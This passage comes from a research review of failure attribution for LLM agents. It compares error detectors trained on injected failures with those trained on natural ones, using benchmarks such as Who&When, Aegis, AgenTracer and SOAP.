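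Correcting any one of the three mistakes still leaves the North ahead by 1 million, so the run has no decisive error. Injecting any one of them into a correct run leaves the South ahead by 1 million, so the run succeeds and the usual procedure discards it. An experimenter who injects one error at a time could therefore try all three mistakes and never produce this failure.

Runs with several mistakes are common. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* examined TRAIL, a collection of 143 real agent runs in which people had marked the errors. Of these runs, 81% had more than one marked error, and the average was four. The errors didn't necessarily combine to cause a failure, since some may have been harmless. An experimenter can inject several errors at once, as Kong and colleagues do for Aegis. To imitate the sales case, the experimenter would have to keep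 each error small and test them in combination.

### Withheld information

Another difficult case is an agent that doesn't pass on something it knows. For example, the searcher might read a note on the website that the 2024 file will be revised, and never mention it. None of its messages is false. It could have mentioned the note at step 2 or in any later message, so the failure doesn't belong to one step.

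An experimenter can delete the warning from a message or instruct the searcher to keep quiet. Deleting it gives a precise label, but a log of the searcher's output will show that it did report the note. Instructing the searcher to keep quiet produces a deliberate omission, whereas in a natural failure the searcher would probably have overlooked the note or thought it unimportant. Either way, the label marks a single point of intervention, which makes the failure look more localised than a natural one.

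### Runs in which success stayed possible

*Structural Baselines* also measured how often a failed run contains a step that made success impossible. Its main collection has 596 failures by customer-service agents on airline and retail tasks. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024. A run counted as a failure if its final database didn't match the correct one. At every point in a failed run, the researchers tested whether the correct actions could still produce the correct database from there. A step counted as decisive if this was possible before the step but not after it.

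Only 66 of the 596 failures (11%) had such a step. The share was 36% on airline tasks and 2% on retail tasks. In the other 530, the agent could still have completed the task right up to the end but did not. For example, the agent in one airline run looked up the customer's details and then handed the case to a human without changing the reservation.

This test is stricter than the standard definition of a decisive error. The standard definition could count handing over the case as the decisive error if a better action at that point would have made the run succeed. But even after a better action, the agent might have given up one step later, and replaying the correct actions doesn't show what the agent itself would have done. Labelling the step where it gave up is therefore a convention.

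The figure of 11% isn't a general rate. On one set of airline tasks, it ranged from 35% for Llama 3.1 8B to zero for Mistral 24B. For GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks in a newer version of the benchmark, it was 87%. (The paper's figures for coding agents are hard to reconcile: 7.6% of 198 failures had a verified decisive step by one count, while another part of the paper locates one in 120 of them.)

Injected failures always have a labelled step, because the experimenter had to intervene somewhere. A benchmark made only of such failures can't test whether a method recognises when no single step was to blame.

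### Failures with several defensible attributions

Experts also disagree about where natural failures went wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* introduced MP-Bench, a set of 289 runs from the same two kinds of system as Who&When. Three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to the failure and wrote what the agent should have done instead. This took about 346 hours.

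All three experts marked only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked. Two experts marked another 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%. Some of the disagreement is about strategy. One expert may think an agent should have searched the web before writing code, while another accepts starting with code. Both views are defensible because either strategy might have worked.

The percentages probably overstate disagreement about the main cause. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so three people could agree on the most serious mistake and still leave many steps marked by only one person, if one of them listed more minor faults.

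MP-Bench ranks steps by how many experts marked them and scores how closely a model's ranking matches, where 1 is perfect. On the longer, hand-designed runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and a random ranking scored 0.13. This is the paper's main evidence that earlier benchmarks are to blame for the models' poor results. However, the score gives partial credit for a list of plausible steps, so it doesn't show that the models can find the exact step, as Who&When requires.

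Injected failures may be just as ambiguous as natural ones, even though each has a recorded label. Experimenters could test this by giving three experts the runs without the labels, under MP-Bench's instructions. If all three marked the injected step in most runs, that would suggest the failures are unusually clear-cut.

### The case for injected failures

Experimenters can take the errors they inject from studies of real runs instead of inventing them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reviews several such studies. Besides MAST, these include a study of 120 single-agent runs, in which agents repeated actions in loops or failed to use their tools' results. Another study, of about 10,000 runs, found that a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan, so an experimenter could reasonably inject more bad plans.

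Language models can also fit an error to its context better than fixed rules can. *FormalRx* (2026) did this with translations of mathematical statements into a formal language that a computer can check. Claude Sonnet 4 read each correct translation, decided which types of error could plausibly occur in it, and wrote a faulty version for each type, producing about 70,000 candidates. The researchers discarded those that didn't compile, and a second model checked and relabelled the rest, which left 52,521. *FormalRx* argues that errors written this way capture subtle changes of meaning that rule-based edits miss.

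However, context doesn't guarantee natural wording. When Wu and colleagues used language models to inject failures, the generated text often included an admission of the mistake, or the mistake was implausible. A later check like the one in *FormalRx* could remove the worst cases.

The strongest argument for injection is that it can produce enough examples of rare errors. If one natural failure in 200 has a particular cause, a collection the size of Who&When has a 40% chance of containing no example. Finding 50 examples would take about 10,000 natural failures, or about 4,600 hours of labelling by hand. If half of all injections make the run fail, an experimenter can produce 50 examples in about 100 attempts. The resulting mix of errors differs from the natural one, but that is an advantage here because rare errors can be made common enough to study.

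The experimenter can correct for the mix afterwards. If $\pi_e$ is the share of error type $e$ among natural failures, which a few hundred labelled runs can estimate roughly, and $\text{acc}_e$ is a method's accuracy on injected errors of that type, its expected accuracy on natural failures is

$$\sum_e \pi_e\, \text{acc}_e.$$

Reweighting the injected results works only if injected and natural errors of the same type are equally hard to attribute, which the results on AFTraj give reason to doubt. It also requires injected examples of every common natural type. In *DataTrace*'s first comparison, no injected example was of the same type as any of the ten real incidents, so reweighting could not have predicted how the models would do on them.

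## Whether training on injected failures carries over to natural ones

An attribution model might learn something useful from injected failures even if they differ from natural ones. To find out, an experimenter could train a model on injected failures alone and test it on natural failures that experts have labelled. The experimenter would need to compare the result with several others, all from the same base model.

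| Training data | What it would show |
|---|---|
| None | Whether training helps at all |
| Injected failures with shuffled labels | How much of the gain comes from learning the answer format and the step numbering |
| Injected failures with correct labels | The result of interest |
| The same number of natural failures | How much accuracy injection costs |
| Injected failures and a few natural ones | Whether injection is useful as a supplement |

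The injected and natural training failures should come from the same agent systems, and the test should use new questions. The test set also has to be large. If two versions of a model disagree on a fifth of the 184 runs in Who&When, a difference of less than about 6.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance. None of the experiments below includes all five versions.

### Training on injected failures alone

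Aegis comes closest to this test. All its failures are injected, and Kong and colleagues tested each model on Who&When before and after training, but they did not train a model on natural failures. The table shows how much training raised each model's micro-F1 for naming the faulty agents.

| Model | Training | Gain on injected failures | Gain on Who&When | Final score on Who&When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
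| Qwen2.5-14B | Supervised | 40.8 | 1.3 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reinforcement | 14.0 | 4.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised | 32.5 | 2.6 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement | 7.9 | 9.9 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | Supervised | 43.5 | 17.7 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | Reinforcement | 24.6 | 23.2 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | Reinforcement | 1.5 | 15.2 | 53.1 |

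Supervised fine-tuning raised the largest model's score by 41 points on injected failures but by only about one point, from 49.9 to 51.1, on the natural failures in Who&When. Even that gain may be overstated, because Kong and colleagues used Who&When to decide when to stop training. They suspect that the score fell with further training because the model began to learn the style of the synthetic data.

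Reinforcement learning did better on Who&When for all three models that had both kinds of training. This may be because it changed only a small set of added weights, which gave the models less room to memorise a style, rather than because of the method itself.

The models trained with reinforcement learning started with scores between 27.8 and 49.9 on Who&When, and all finished between 50.8 and 54.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.6 without this training. Training on Aegis therefore seems to have brought weaker models to a level stronger models had already reached.

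Part of the improvement may come from learning to give a usable answer. Early in training, Qwen3-8B with reasoning often wrote so much that it ran out of space before answering, but it soon learned to finish in time. It then gained 15.2 points on natural failures and only 1.5 on injected ones, so the larger gain doesn't look like a skill learned on injected failures and carried over. Training on shuffled labels would show how much of such a gain is unrelated to diagnosis.

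The ability to name the kind of error hardly carried over. The supervised 14-billion-parameter model scored 9.9 on Who&When, while guessing at random among the 14 kinds would be right about 7% of the time. The labels for the kind of error are less certain than the others, because Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned them from the experts' written explanations.

The weak transfer may have causes besides injection. Even on injected failures, the supervised model did slightly worse than its base model on runs from Magentic-One and smolagents, which supply little of the training data. The hand-crafted part of Who&When comes entirely from Magentic-One, so the model may have struggled there because the system was unfamiliar. The labels in Who&When also mark one agent per run as at fault, while those in Aegis often mark several, so a model that has learned to name two agents would lose points. A fairer test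 would use natural failures from frameworks that are common in Aegis, such as LLM-Debate and MacNet.

### Training on a mixture

AgenTracer-8B was trained on both injected and natural failures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested it on both parts of Who&When, with and without giving it the correct answer to the task. The table compares its accuracy in each test with that of the best other model and that of its base model before this training.

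| Test | AgenTracer-8B | Best other model | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Without the answer* | | | |
| Algorithm-generated, agent | 63.7% | 65.1% (DeepSeek-R1) | 60.3% |
| Algorithm-generated, step | 37.3% | 38.8% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 5.6% |
| Hand-crafted, agent | 63.8% | 60.3% (Qwen3-Coder) | 39.5% |
| Hand-crafted, step | 20.7% | 19.0% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3.4% |
| *With the answer* | | | |
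| Algorithm-generated, agent | 69.6% | 66.7% (DeepSeek-R1) | 58.7% |
| Algorithm-generated, step | 42.9% | 40.7% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 4.0% |
| Hand-crafted, agent | 69.1% | 56.9% (DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4) | 42.1% |
| Hand-crafted, step | 20.7% | 17.2% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 1.7% |

AgenTracer-8B leads every test when it is given the answer, but without it trails DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly on the algorithm-generated runs. Most of these differences are tiny. For example, without the answer, it beats Claude at finding the faulty step in hand-crafted runs by one run out of 58. Still, matching much larger models from 2025 is a good result for a model with 8 billion parameters.

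On the algorithm-generated runs, the improvement over the base model, Qwen3-8B, is large for steps but small for agents. Without the answer, the base model named the right agent 60.3% of the time but the right step 5.6% of the time, less than half as often as random guessing would. It may have detected some errors but given the wrong step number. If so, learning to number the steps correctly would explain part of the gain.

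The main experiments in *AgenTracer* don't include a version trained only on injected failures or one trained only on natural failures, so they don't show how much injection contributed. The ablation in *AgentForesight* doesn't show this either, because it compares stages of training rather than sources of failures.

The training and test questions may also overlap. TracerTraj, AFTraj-2K and Aegis all include runs on questions from GAIA, as does Who&When. The test runs are new to the models, but the training data may include other agents' attempts at the same questions.

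*CoEvo-RSI* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined training on TracerTraj, AFTraj and a third dataset, CORRECT-Error, with automatic changes to the prompts and tools around the model. On TraceElephant's natural failures, the system, which uses Qwen3.5-9B, named the right agent 14.2 percentage points more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The result is promising, but the redesigned prompts and tools may account for much of the gap.

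### Better diagnosis or fewer alarms

AgentForesight-7B's training appears to carry over best. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report that the model found the exact step in 57.7% of cases on Who&When, compared with 36.6% for its untrained base model. All the models in this test acted as monitors and could not see later steps.

However, the percentages don't seem to share a denominator. The table gives whole numbers that fit both the step and agent scores of each model.

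| Model | Step accuracy | Counts that fit | Agent accuracy | Counts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | 57.7% | 15 of 26 | 73.1% | 19 of 26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.1% | 16 of 42 | 66.7% | 28 of 42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.2% | 16 of 43 | 65.1% | 28 of 43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 36.6% | 15 of 41 | 58.5% | 24 of 41 |

A likely explanation is that each score covers only the runs in which that model raised an alarm. If these counts are right, AgentForesight-7B found no more faulty steps than its base model and named the right agent in five fewer runs. Its accuracy was higher because it raised far fewer alarms. The counts are inferred from rounded percentages, and multiples of them would fit too, so this isn't certain.

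Raising fewer alarms can make a monitor more useful, but every run in Who&When failed, so raising no alarm on a run there is always a mistake. Reporting the share of all test runs in which the monitor identified the correct step would show whether the training improved diagnosis.

### Using the diagnosis to repair a run

A diagnosis could be useful even if it doesn't exactly match an expert's label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this by having AgenTracer-8B read a failed run without access to the correct answer, then giving its written reasoning to the agents for their next attempt. They did this for three rounds with the systems MaAS, OWL Workforce and MetaGPT.

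Performance gains ranged from 4.8% for OWL Workforce on GAIA to 14.2% for MaAS on mathematics problems. Two earlier feedback methods, Self-Refine and CRITIC, did worse, although both used GPT-4.1. CRITIC lowered the accuracy of MaAS on GAIA by 5.5% by the third round.

None of the training runs came from MaAS, so the feedback can help a system the model wasn't trained on. But the comparison doesn't include feedback from the untrained Qwen3-8B or a retry without feedback, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from attribution training, or from the injected failures in particular. The agents also received the model's full reasoning, which may contain useful advice even when the model identifies the wrong step.

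### Learning from successful runs

Some methods avoid the problem of unrealistic injected errors by not using injected labels. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, present OAT, which learns only from successful runs. They collected 103 such runs from a tool-use benchmark, used about 80% for training, and kept the rest for choosing settings.

A language model first turns each step into a list of numbers, $h_t$. A small network learns how these numbers usually change over a successful run and produces an expected value, $\hat{h}_t$, for each step. In a failed run, OAT gives each step the score

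$$e_t = \lVert h_t - \hat{h}_t \rVert^2,$$

so the most unusual steps get the highest scores. In the sales example, OAT would have to find the choice of the 2023 file more unusual than the crash at step 6. This could be difficult, because the wrong file looks normal and crashes may be rare in successful runs.

On Who&When, OAT's three highest-scoring steps included the labelled one in 45.1% of failures. GPT-5's answers included it in 27.5%, with no limit on how many steps it could name. OAT had three chances to be right, so its figure is not a step-level accuracy. In Yeh and colleagues' baseline, one random guess was right 13.7% of the time, so three different guesses would include the right step about 41% of the time. OAT's lead over GPT-5 is therefore little evidence of its ability to diagnose failures.

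OAT's ranking of all the steps in a run provides better evidence. It scores the labelled step above a randomly chosen other step about 76% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-5. OAT takes about 16 milliseconds per run once the language model has processed the text.

### Learning from failures without labels

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* presents SOAP, a method that learns from failed runs whose faulty steps are unlabelled. SOAP assumes that most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so it finds common patterns in the language model's representations of the steps and gives high scores to steps that fit selected patterns poorly.

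The step with the highest score is often a consequence of the error, so SOAP also passes some of each score back to earlier steps. The final score of step $i$ is

$$\tilde{S}_i = S_i + \gamma B_i,$$

where $S_i$ is its own score and $B_i$ is a weighted average of the scores of later steps. The weights depend on how much attention the language model pays to step $i$ when it reads each later step, and $\gamma$ controls the size of the correction. If the rows from 2023 at step 11 look unusual and the model connects them with the file opened at step 2, then step 2 receives part of the blame.

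The following table compares step-level accuracy on Who&When for methods that weren't given the correct answer. The figures for AgenTracer-8B come from its own paper and cover all 184 runs. The others come from the SOAP study, which tested each method on half of the runs and averaged the results over three random splits.

| Method | Source of training data | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|
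| ErrorProbe with GPT-5 | None | 49.2% | 16.1% |
| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B | Unlabelled natural failures | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| AgenTracer-8B | Injected and natural failures | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| OAT with Qwen3.5-9B | Successful runs | 16.7% | 10.1% |
| StepFinder with Qwen3.5-9B | Failures written by a language model | 15.9% | 13.3% |
| Random guess | None | 12.1% | 5.1% |

SOAP is the best of the trained methods here. ErrorProbe, which uses one model to analyse the run and another to verify the diagnosis, does slightly better than SOAP on the short algorithm-generated runs but much worse on the long hand-crafted ones. Newer general models may already match SOAP on the long runs. Claude Opus 4.8's result in Zheng and colleagues' tests works out at 39%, though those tests used different samples and prompts.

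SOAP finds patterns without labels but uses labels to choose its settings, including which layer of the language model to read and which patterns to use. The researchers chose these settings using 20% of the labelled runs in each part of Who&When, or about 25 short runs and 12 long ones.

Those choices seem to matter a lot. When the researchers replaced the learned patterns with random ones and chose the settings again, SOAP still found 33.3% of the errors in the short runs and 25.3% in the long ones. Learning from the failures raises these figures, but much of the accuracy must come from the choice of settings, the correction for later steps, or simple properties of the representations.

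### A few natural labels against many synthetic ones

The same study contains a rough version of the missing comparison between synthetic and natural training data. The SOAP researchers trained a simple classifier on the labelled natural runs that SOAP uses for choosing its settings. They also retrained *StepFinder* on its original training data, thousands of failures written by a language model, using representations from the same model that the simple classifier uses.

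With Qwen3.5-9B, the simple classifier found the right step in 43.9% of the short runs and 20.7% of the long ones, compared with 15.9% and 13.3% for StepFinder. The researchers also tested both methods on two parts of TraceElephant and repeated all the tests with a second language model. The simple classifier did better in all eight comparisons, though by only 0.3 points in one of them.

The classifier trained on a couple of dozen natural labels therefore outperformed StepFinder, which was trained on thousands of synthetic ones. But the comparison favoured the classifier, because its training runs came from the same agent systems as the test runs. StepFinder is also a different kind of network, and the researchers replaced the part that processes text, which may have made it perform worse. Its training failures weren't injected into real runs, so the result may not hold for injected failures.

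Someone building an attribution model could sensibly start by labelling about 30 natural failures from the target system, which would take about 14 hours at the rate of the Who&When annotators. If a simple classifier trained on those beats a model trained on thousands of injected failures, the injected data may not be worth generating, at least for that system.

### Recognising injected mistakes but not natural ones

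Wu and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, though on a different problem. They tried to teach three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to notice and repair their own mistakes in multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. After training on injected multiplication errors, the models missed many natural ones.

In a fifth of the training solutions, they replaced one to four correct steps with wrong ones. After each wrong step, they inserted the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The training taught the models to produce the admission and the correction but not the mistake. For comparison, they trained a second version of each model on correct solutions only.

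Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than five points. On Sudoku, it rose by about ten points for two models and not at all for the third. Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of injected Sudoku mistakes but only 8% of natural ones. In multiplication, it recognised 78% of natural mistakes but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of injected ones. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the original mistake.

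The injected multiplication errors included nearly all of the errors the models made themselves, so the same could happen with attribution. Even if a dataset contained every common kind of agent error, a model trained on it might learn to recognise only the situations in which an experimenter inserted them.

Attribution may be easier, though, because an attribution model is usually told that the run failed, can use later evidence such as the 2023 dates, and doesn't have to produce the correct step. The models in Wu and colleagues' study had to recognise a mistake immediately, without being told whether there was one. That task is closer to monitoring a run in progress, as AgentForesight-7B does, than to diagnosing a finished one.

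The models in this study were already looking for another model's mistakes, which might seem easier to find than their own. The natural mistakes came from the versions trained only on correct solutions, although those versions were very similar to the models checking them.

Wu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning works better for self-correction because a model learns from its own mistakes. This doesn't explain why reinforcement learning transferred better in Aegis, where the attribution model learned from its own answers but the failures it diagnosed were still injected.

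A direct test for attribution would train two models by the same method and change only the source of the errors. One model would learn from errors that a language model was instructed to write, and the other from errors that the agents made themselves when the experimenter reran the same step many times. Both sets would have the same kinds of error at the same steps, so comparing the two models on natural failures would show whether the source of the errors matters.
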